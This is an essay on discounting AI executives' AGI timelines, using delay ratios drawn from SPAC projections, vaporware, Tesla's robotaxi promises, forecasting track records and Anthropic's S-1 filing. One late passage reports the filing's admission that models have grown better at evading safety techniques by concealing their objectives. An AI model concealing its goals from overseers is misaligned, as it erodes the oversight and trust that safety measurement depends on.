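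American companies have also published more forecasts when they had less reason to fear lawsuits. A blank-check company, or SPAC, is a shell that raises money on the stock market and then merges with a private business, which becomes public without an ordinary share offering. A law protecting good-faith forecasts covered these mergers but not ordinary offerings. Companies going public in the ordinary way therefore rarely published projections, while most of those merging with a SPAC did.

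In *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) collected projections from two decades of SPAC mergers. The projections extended nearly four years ahead on average. Companies met only 35 percent of the revenue forecasts that could be checked by the time of the study, and they met longer forecasts less often. They projected average revenue growth of 116 percent a year, while companies that had recently gone public in the ordinary way actually grew by 41 percent a year.

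These growth rates can be turned into a delay. A company with sales of $10 million that grows by 116 percent will reach $21.6 million in one year. At 41 percent growth it will need t years, where:

1.41^t = 2.16, so t = ln 2.16 / ln 1.41 ≈ 2.2

The company would take 2.2 times as long as it had forecast. This delay ratio, the actual time divided by the forecast time, is only approximate because it compares one group's projections with another group's results.

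In the year after merging with a SPAC, only 38 percent of companies issued any forecast, and those forecasts looked an average of seven months ahead. The companies may have been unusually optimistic to begin with, but they forecast much less once they had the money and less to gain, which suggests that their long projections before the merger were partly a sales tool.

*Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) summarizes a study of 142 mergers with SPACs, shell companies that take private firms public. Share prices responded better, at least briefly, the more growth a company forecast. *Investors lose out when investing in 'blank-check' SPACs* (Manne, 2022) reports that the companies that forecast the most growth were also the least likely to achieve it. In January 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission increased the legal risk of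 making such forecasts (*The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

### Launch dates for software and driverless cars

Forecasts of when a product will arrive are closer to AI timelines. Software companies have long announced products that arrive late or never, which the industry calls vaporware. Most delays could be honest, since programmers are known to be bad at estimating how long their work will take. But a company can also gain from announcing a date it doesn't expect to meet. Customers may put off buying a competitor's program if they think a better one is only months away, and a small company may decide not to enter the market.

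Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, modeled the use of vaporware to keep competitors out and compared the model with the record of software announcements. They concluded that some companies did this deliberately. The managers Rogers and Stocken studied apparently had the same aim but pursued it by sounding pessimistic. A company can discourage rivals either by making the market look poor or by making its own lead look large, so we can't tell which way a lab will bias its forecasts just from knowing that it wants to hold off competitors.

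The best-known series of missed forecasts is about driverless cars. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car, without a steering wheel or pedals, in commercial service by 2021. It never did, and in October 2022 it announced the closure of Argo AI, the company developing the system. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla as well as xAI, said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla missed that date, and it also missed the one Musk set in April 2019, when he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

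Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a small fleet and an employee in each car to monitor it. In January 2026 Musk announced the first rides there without an employee on board. In 2019 he had promised a million driverless cars by the end of 2020, 20 months away. The first rides without an employee took 81 months, so the delay ratio is about four even if a handful of cars counts as success.

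Some of this was probably honest error, because driving turned out to involve very many rare and awkward situations. But Tesla also gave investors a more optimistic account than it gave a regulator. In January 2021 Musk told investors he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. In March, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' notes of a call with the company, Tesla's head of Autopilot software said that a statement by Musk about the technology did not match engineering reality. This doesn't prove that Musk disbelieved his own forecast, because the two accounts came from different people.

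A company's missed deadlines can make a technology seem slower to arrive than it was. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. If Musk had predicted in 2019 that some company would do this by the end of 2020, he would have been right. Most AGI timelines are about when any developer will first build AGI, so applying Tesla's delay ratio to them is probably too pessimistic.

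### Optimism or deliberate misstatement

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has spent much of his career distinguishing optimism from deliberate misstatement. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planners had estimated, and the average overrun was 28 percent.

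The researchers argued that honest mistakes should go in both directions and shrink as planners learn, but these errors went mostly in one direction and had not shrunk in 70 years. They concluded that planners and promoters had lied to get projects approved. Sincere optimism could produce much the same pattern, though, because each new team may believe its own project will avoid the usual problems. Flyvbjerg later accepted both explanations. He attributed more of the error to optimism when planners are under little pressure, and more to deliberate misstatement when they are competing hard for approval or money.

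A reader who only wants to know when a railway will open can look up how late similar railways were and add that delay to the forecast, whatever caused it. Flyvbjerg recommends the same method to planners. The cause matters more when the reader applies an average delay from one setting to another. If planners are misstating deliberately, their errors will change with the audience and the penalty, so the average may mislead. A reader should not, for example, use an AI executive's usual error with investors to adjust the executive's testimony against a bill.

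### A starting estimate

The studies measure different things, and only some of their results can be turned into delays.

| Forecasters | Size | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters' analysts | Recommended shares did 18.4 points worse over a year | Shares that other brokers recommended | Michaely and Womack |
| Optimistic analysts | 90 percent likelier to move to a top firm | Equally accurate analysts | Hong and Kubik |
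| Company managers | Too high in troubled companies and too low in concentrated industries when hard to check; no single average | Forecasts by other companies | Rogers and Stocken |
| Companies merging with SPACs | 116 percent projected growth against 41 percent; delay ratio about 2.2 | Actual growth after ordinary listings | Blankespoor and colleagues |
| Tesla on robotaxis, 2019 | Delay ratio of at least 4 | First rides without an employee | Musk's statements |
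| Planners of transport projects | Actual costs 28 percent higher on average | Planners' estimates | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |

A delay ratio of about 2 is a reasonable starting point for a dated forecast made to investors. It is close to the SPAC figure, which is based on many companies, whereas Tesla's ratio of 4 comes from one famously optimistic speaker. The range should be wide, perhaps from 1 to 4.

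That ratio includes both honest error and shading, and none of these studies shows how much of it is each. Splitting the extra time equally is a guess, but it is easy to revise. If an executive seeking money says AGI is three years away, a ratio of 2 puts it six years away. Under an equal split, the executive privately expects it in four and a half years, and the other year and a half is honest error.

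The estimate applies only where the audience rewards early dates. Managers trying to discourage competitors erred toward pessimism. So a lab leader who is talking down a rival's prospects or opposing a safety rule may name a date that is too late, and doubling the time until that date would make the error worse.

### How closely AI labs resemble these cases

AI labs have at least as much at stake, because even a small shift in investors' expectations can change a leading lab's value by billions of dollars. Their forecasts are also harder to check than a SPAC's revenue forecast, which can be compared with actual revenue on a known date, because an executive who never defined AGI can dispute for years whether it has arrived. If managers slant their forecasts more when they are harder to check, lab leaders probably slant theirs more than most of the people in these studies.

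There is also good reason to expect smaller errors. Researchers and journalists studied SPACs, vaporware and driverless cars partly because all three had disappointed people. Technologies that arrived on time are studied less often in this way, so a delay ratio taken from the failures will be too high.

AI has also recently progressed faster than most outsiders expected. By METR's estimate, for example, it reached a 16-hour time horizon about nine months ahead of Greenblatt's trend line. Driverless cars did not repeatedly beat expectations in this way. They also had to be safe in traffic from the first day, while an AI system that writes software can fail repeatedly and try again.

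But outsiders' mistakes do not prove that insiders are right. Suppose a lab leader says AGI is two years away, an academic says 20, and it takes five. The academic was much further off, but the lab leader's delay ratio was still 2.5. Fast progress on software may also reveal little about work that depends on slow physical experiments, as Hassabis objected to Amodei at Davos.

Halving the excess delay, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.5, roughly allows for these differences. The executive's three years then become four and a half instead of six. The range of ratios should still extend to 4, because nobody yet knows whether the last few abilities AI lacks will take as long to develop as driverless cars took to handle rare situations. Lab leaders' own past forecasts are better evidence than any of these comparisons, so where they exist, a ratio calculated from them should replace the 1.5.

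## How AI insiders' past forecasts turned out

Lab leaders have now made enough short-range forecasts for outsiders to measure how late the predicted events tend to be, but the result depends heavily on which forecasts they count. Focusing on Elon Musk's missed dates leads to a different verdict than focusing on how few people expected AI to solve famous mathematics problems in 2026.

### How to score a speaker

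A scorer should finish the list of forecasts before looking up any outcomes. The list should cover a set period, such as 2025, and include every dated forecast the speaker made in it, even dull ones that no newspaper repeated. The scorer should then restate each forecast as a claim that events could contradict.

Forecasters can make their predictions easier to score by giving probabilities for specific tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* lists two tasks in each of five fields, and gives AI about an 80 percent chance of managing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of managing the harder one. If these estimates are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. But a prediction involving a mathematics journal proved more ambiguous than the author had assumed.

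An event that arrives early has a delay ratio below 1. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are errors of the same size in opposite directions, but their average is 1.25, which makes the speaker's predictions look too early overall. The median avoids most of this distortion.

When a speaker repeats a forecast with a new date, the fairest summary treats the series as one opinion rather than several independent predictions, and gives the ratio of actual to predicted wait for both the first and last forecasts. Suppose a founder says "next year" every year for ten years, and the event happens in the tenth. The ratio is 10 for the first forecast and 1 for the last.

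Events that have not happened yet are the hardest to handle. Suppose an executive made five forecasts, each predicting an event in ten months. Three of the events happened after 8, 15 and 20 months, so their ratios of actual to forecast time are 0.8, 1.5 and 2. The other two still have not happened after 12 and 30 months, so their ratios will be above 1.2 and 3. Dropping these two would give a median of 1.5, which makes the executive look more accurate by leaving out the worst miss.

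Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which works here as follows:

1. At a ratio of 0.8, one of the five events arrives, leaving 80 percent still to come.
2. The forecast that is open at 1.2 then leaves the count, because nobody knows what will happen to it.
3. At 1.5, one of the remaining three events arrives, leaving two-thirds of 80 percent, or 53 percent.
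4. At 2, one of the remaining two arrives, leaving half of 53 percent, or 27 percent.

The share of forecasts that haven't yet come true falls below half at a ratio of 2, so the median is 2. The method assumes that the forecast still open at a ratio of 1.2 will do about as well as the others, which could be wrong if the executive has recently started making bolder forecasts.

Short and long forecasts need separate tallies because a three-month delay doubles the length of a three-month forecast but adds only 5 percent to a five-year one. The scoring period also limits how large a delay a scorer can measure. In an 18-month window, a scorer can observe an event taking up to nine times as long as a two-month forecast predicted, but only 1.5 times as long as a 12-month forecast predicted. If a forecast's date lies beyond the window, the only error a scorer can detect so far is that the event came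 early.

### Benjamin Todd's comparison

The broadest recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, scored his own forecasts and those of AI company leaders, AI researchers, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) against 18 months of progress ending in October 2026.

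Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. The table lists his main comparisons.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd, higher than most: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 40 percent at the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above average: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
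| METR's time horizon, at 80 percent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

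Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI researchers did better but still expected it to be too slow. In the last row, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median forecast of about 29 years for something that took 21 months, a delay ratio of roughly 0.06. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving one by December 2027.

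For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, "and only a little". Todd's rule of thumb is that events they put six months away took six to 18 months, a delay ratio of 1 to 3. The geometric mean of that range is about 1.7, close to the 1.5 suggested by other industries, so the starting estimate needs little change for short forecasts about what AI can do.

Todd also explains why he underestimated progress himself. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. They follow a curve on which going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, so low scores can climb surprisingly quickly. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts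 became more accurate. These were honest errors, and other outsiders may well have made them too.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

### How the choice of forecasts affects the verdict

The groups Todd compared did not all answer the same questions. LEAP's members gave numbers for named benchmarks on fixed dates. Lab leaders usually make broader predictions, such as how much code AI will write or when it will match a Nobel Prize winner, and someone has to judge when those have come true. These differences weaken the finding that leaders came closer than superforecasters.

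The timing of the comparison also favors Todd's conclusion. In October 2026, a forecast for December that AI had already passed was certain to be too low, but a forecast that AI had not yet reached still had two months to come true. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year had not yet been reached, and he admits it may prove too optimistic. The same problem affects the mathematics question, where a survey date of 2054 can already be proven too late, but no one will be able to show that it was too early for decades.

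Lab leaders get a corresponding benefit because the deadlines for their most ambitious forecasts have not passed. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Amodei said in early 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". If 2027 ends without such systems, the leaders' record will look worse than it does in Todd's comparison.

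Other forecasters did better than Todd's headline suggests. The median forecast in the AI 2025 forecasting survey for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Another set of forecasters expected a lower score on this mathematics benchmark a year later. The survey respondents underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, expecting 88 percent when AI scored 81.

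Lists of famous predictions support the opposite conclusion from Todd's. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" public forecasts in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had graded five of its 11 forecasts and counted one as correct, the forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included forecasts by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The LessWrong contributor jessicata, who grades predictions every year, likewise found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated AI, but warned that people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive progress.

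Leaders' boldest forecasts are a poor sample of what they say, and counting only hits and misses treats an event that comes three months late like one that never comes. Todd's benchmarks are also a poor sample of tasks, since developers can most easily train AI to do tasks that have scores. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because leaders' boldest forecasts have usually failed to come true on time, while AI has still progressed faster than most outsiders expected.

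Todd also has a stake in finding that the executives were nearly right. In March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing executives' hype. But he published his own wrong forecasts too, and most of them predicted slower progress than occurred.

### What individual leaders got right and wrong

Musk has the clearest record of repeatedly pushing back his predicted dates. In late 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. jessicata graded this prediction mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure". By October 2026 his date was 2026 or 2027.

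Musk's first forecast was about general ability, and AI still fails at plenty of work that skilled people do. Counting the forecast as open gives it a delay ratio of at least 2. A generous judge could give him partial credit, because AI has since outdone every living mathematician on some problems. His certainty deserves as much suspicion as his dates, since he has also said AI will "100%" exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

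Altman admitted to some over-optimism in an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, *Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible*. Headlines made it easy to misunderstand what he had been wrong about. *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time* (Wright, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the economy just has so much inertia" and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He explained that people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same ways.

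Altman was therefore talking about how quickly people adopt AI. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry soon after it appeared in 2023. He said he still copies and pastes text and keeps to-do lists by hand, although OpenAI's Codex could do this for him. Slow adoption could also explain one of the misses counted by AI Forecast Ledger, Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

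The admission did not go much against Altman's interests. Wright calls it a "camouflaged sales pitch" because Altman also said that slow adoption would make the transition smoother, a reassuring message while the public was protesting against data centers. The admission is still useful evidence about where his forecasts go wrong, but it gives no reason to push back his dates for what AI will be able to do.

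OpenAI appears to have met its research-intern goal. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

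Whether OpenAI met the goal depends on how often the intern has to succeed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. A system with that record can probably finish some tasks that take several days, but it would be surprising if it finished most of them.

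The goal was also partly in OpenAI's control, since the company could put more staff and computing power toward it and decide when its measurements were good enough. Because Altman had said "plausible," missing the date would not have clearly proved him wrong. He deserves some credit, since the announcement came on time and the agents' abilities are real, but less than he would for a forecast that outsiders would judge.

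Insiders have also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Even if OpenAI made the forecast at the start of 2025, the delay ratio is only 0.56. But "pretty confident" suggests a cautious date, so OpenAI's median was probably earlier than 2028.

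Some of the less famous forecasts were good. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In March, METR estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more, although a time horizon is only a rough measure of how long a model can work on its own. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast in 2025 as "pure fantasy".

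| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, late 2024: AI smarter than any single human | About 12 months | Still open after about 24 | At least 2 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code | 3 to 6 months | At least 14, for merged code at Anthropic | At least 2.3 |
| Schrittwieser, 2025: AI works a full day alone | Until mid-2026 | By March 2026, using METR's estimate | Below 1 |
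| OpenAI, 2025: "more significant discoveries" | Until 2028 or later | By September 2026 | 0.56 at most |
| Altman, October 2025: intern-level research assistant | 11 months | Just over 10, by OpenAI's count | About 1 |

These five forecasts are examples with known or partly known outcomes, so their median would mean little. They suggest that an insider's record varies with the subject. Amodei and Musk expected very broad changes too soon, while OpenAI was too cautious about mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

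### How outsiders did

Superforecasters made their best-known mistake in a 2022 forecasting tournament, when they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of earning a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for school students. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that AI achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025.

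One surprise does not show that a forecaster is bad, but this one would favor someone who had given the medal a 20 percent chance over the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of nearly 9. Superforecasters later also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They seem to have expected AI to change as slowly as the political events they became known for forecasting.

Earlier surveys show that experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. A 2016 survey asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored their forecasts for 12 of these milestones and found that six were too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90 percent range. Language models then surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to an article from Planned Obsolescence. An Open Philanthropy analysis of AI forecasts on the website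 Metaculus also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Forecasters may therefore have started to underestimate progress only when it sped up.

AI 2027 erred in the other direction. Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many measurable predictions in the scenario and graded the ones for 2025 themselves. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the measurable quantities moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a delay ratio of about 1.5. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

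The scenario's individual predictions varied in accuracy. AI scored 74.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its market value fell short of the prediction. Progress on time horizons was at 66 percent of the pace in the scenario's original graph, which contained an error, and at 104 percent of the pace in the corrected version.

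The 65 percent also depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged the categories, but a plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75 percent, partly because seven concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Todd puts the pace up to late 2026 at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's, which lowers the delay ratio to between 1.1 and 1.4. That is a strong record for a scenario many readers considered extreme. The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast, so some delay was to be expected.

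### Did the labs hire optimists?

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it directly.

AI Impacts tested this on a collection of published predictions. AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, whose dates were several decades earlier than those of people outside the field. This order fits the argument, but AI Impacts acknowledges that it could also arise because people closer to the work know more. Each gap is therefore at best an upper limit on the bias. The data also predate today's language models and cover few people, with only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000.

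AI Impacts nevertheless attributes most of the gap to the people working on AGI, because there are fewer of them. Suppose they make up 10 percent of a field and expect AGI 20 years sooner than everyone else. If the field's average forecast is exactly right, the AGI group is 18 years too early and the rest are two years too late.

But the field's average forecast may be wrong. Over the past 18 months, the broader group of researchers' forecasts about mathematics have turned out to be decades too late. If the same is true of their AGI forecasts, most of the gap between insiders and the field comes from errors by researchers outside the labs, and adjusting insiders' forecasts for "optimism" would make them less accurate.

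Later surveys cannot separate the two explanations either. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and checked whether the people who replied differed from those who did not. That check cannot detect a bias in who became an AI researcher. Sarma and colleagues report that the survey's median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The wider field has been moving toward the insiders' view, which would be odd if that view came only from selective hiring. But some researchers may have shifted their forecasts because lab leaders were so confident in public, not because of new evidence.

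Forecasts that people made before they joined a lab are more revealing. In 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams says it held up surprisingly well. The date in Shane Legg's 2009 forecast has not arrived yet, and in 2025 he still gave AGI a 50 percent chance within three years. But people remember both men's early views partly because AI has since done well. A fair test would also include everyone who expected AGI soon in 2009 and then left the field disappointed.

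Comparing the industry and university members of a panel such as LEAP could provide a better test, since they answer the same questions at the same time. If the industry members were more accurate on questions with known outcomes, their earlier dates for AGI would deserve more weight. Until such results exist, it is safest not to treat agreement among lab staff as independent confirmation, because a hundred colleagues who joined because they expected AGI soon add much less evidence than a hundred people who reached that view separately.

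### Why the record may not extend to superintelligence

Forecasters who always predict rapid progress look skilled when progress is rapid. Suppose one forecaster does this and another can tell when rapid progress is coming. In a fast period, each gets eight of ten forecasts right, so their scores do not show which one is skilled. In a slow period, the first might get two right and the second still eight. Todd's 18 months contain many measures but only one period of rapid progress, and several of the measures rose for the same reason, so they provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

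Most forecasts that outsiders have been able to score concern tasks with clear answers, and AI does much worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success, comparing estimates from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

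A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. Williams reports that time horizons have lately doubled every three to four months, so real work would be 15 to 20 months behind the benchmarks if it followed the same trend. Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026. If that continues, the delay will lengthen, and a ratio measured on benchmarks will be too low for forecasts about automating research.

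Claims about superintelligence also depend on events that no one has a track record of forecasting. Williams divides these claims into three parts: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and those systems will then transform the world within a few years. He thinks the record supports the people making these claims on the direction of progress, but he has doubts about its speed and scale. A correct forecast of a mathematics score is little evidence of how fast AI could improve itself or whether it would run short of chips.

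Even good forecasters have done badly at predicting how society will change. Nardo (2026) observes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario mostly came true, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. Forecasters can predict computing power by extending a steady trend, but that method doesn't work for elections. Altman made the same kind of error when he misjudged how quickly people would adopt AI.

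Using Todd's rule to lengthen insiders' longer forecasts therefore gives a rough guess. In October 2026 Hassabis put AGI two to three years away. Multiplying that wait by ratios from 1 to 3 gives dates from late 2028 to late 2035. The ratios come from forecasts of about six months, and nobody has yet been able to check whether a lab leader's three-year forecasts slip by the same proportion.

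## Comparing public statements with filings, spending and departures

A forecaster's record shows how far off the forecasts tend to be, but not whether the forecaster believed them. To test that, a reader can compare the forecasts with what the same people said or did on the subject when they had more to lose. A mistake in an essay may embarrass an executive, but the same mistake in a share-offering document can cost the company billions of dollars. A computing contract can commit the company to years of payments, and an employee who resigns may lose unvested shares.

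The comparison works only if the reader first writes down the belief being tested. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said there was a better than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, Axios reported. If Anthropic's other leaders agree, the company should describe self-improving AI to investors as central to its business and spend heavily on research. If it told investors that self-improving AI was a remote possibility, Clark's forecast would look like a personal opinion or publicity.

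### Why a first share offering is different

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Readers can still give it more weight than an essay because investors can sue over false statements in it.

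Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the final version of the registration statement contained an important false statement or left out an important fact. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and they usually do not have to prove that they read the document. Directors, underwriters and the executives who signed can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defense. Someone who sues over a statement in an essay or interview generally has to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

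A buyer who paid $83 for a share that has fallen to $60 by the time of the lawsuit could recover up to $23, minus any part of the fall that the company can attribute to other causes. Three weeks after the first filing, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the eventual offering price of $83, that many shares would cost about $68 billion, the most that buyers could recover under Section 11.

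The 1995 law that protected SPACs' projections largely shields a listed company from liability for a forecast if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which investors have no public record of the company's earlier forecasts to go by. Courts still give some protection to forecasts in these offerings if they come with specific warnings, and they tend to treat vague enthusiasm as something no investor would rely on. But a company that puts a date in its first prospectus takes a greater legal risk than it would a year later as a listed company.

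A company can still be liable for a statement it introduces with "we believe." In 2015 the Supreme Court held that this can happen if the company did not really hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that would have changed how a reasonable investor understood it.

Liability also gives companies a reason to warn about almost everything. Suppose a company thinks a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening, and that if it happened, lawsuits for failing to mention the risk would cost $10 billion. Omitting the warning costs $200 million on average, while including it costs almost nothing. Since the company would include the same warning if the chance were 40 percent, a reader can infer only that its lawyers thought the chance was above some very low level.

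Statements about what the company is already doing, or what its own estimates show, therefore deserve more weight than statements about what "may" or "could" happen.

### Anthropic's filing and its leaders' essays

Anthropic's filing supports its leaders' claims about AI improving AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Every company warns investors about competition, but fewer say they must achieve self-improving technology. A company that privately thought this was far off would take a legal risk by describing its business that way.

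Anthropic added a more specific statement a week later, in the first amendment, filed on November 2. The company told investors that internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its own safety policy (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

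The "may" in that sentence is defensive. But Anthropic also stated as a fact that its internal estimates pointed this way, and it could be sued if that were false. That makes the sentence better evidence than Amodei's remark in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster", though the two agree. The sentence supports the direction of Clark's forecast more than its date, because AI can speed up research dramatically long before it does all of the research itself. The addition may reflect newer estimates, or only more cautious lawyers.

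Anthropic was bolder a week later in a video for prospective investors. Willison (2026) transcribed the part in which Tom Brown, another co-founder, explains "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a lab train the same model with less computing power. A fourfold multiplier, for example, cuts the computing power needed from 100 units to 25. According to the video, Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself", so that their number grows faster and faster. Investors can also sue over such a video, but under a different section of the law, and the seller isn't liable if it took reasonable care. Anthropic's wording therefore went from "may" to "will" in a video that was meant to sell shares and was held to a looser legal standard. Its wording had shifted in much the same way in 2025, between its White House submission and the blog post about that submission.

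The filing describes catastrophic risk more mildly than Anthropic's leaders do elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The filing's statement would be true whether he thought the chance was 25 percent or zero, as long as other people at Anthropic and outside researchers had raised concerns.

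Commentators disagreed about how candid this was. Nolan called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz compared them with what Anthropic's own people usually say and thought the company was playing the danger down "quite a lot". His comparison is the useful one for testing whether those people believe what they say, but the gap he found is only weak evidence that Amodei exaggerates in his essays. A company selling shares does not want to frighten buyers, and its lawyers prefer sentences that cannot turn out to be false, so the filing would probably be milder even if Amodei meant every word.

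Some of the less dramatic passages are more informative. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It also acknowledged that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The statements about the models' work and about concealment describe the present, and neither is flattering to a company known for safety.

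The filing was a poor guide to whether Anthropic would slow down on its own. Mowshowitz took it to mean that the company would bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced the two-month delay in training the next model and the 14-day wait, and Anthropic took both steps alone. Companies can change their plans, and an S-1 records what a company was prepared to defend in court when it filed, which is often less than its leaders intend to do.

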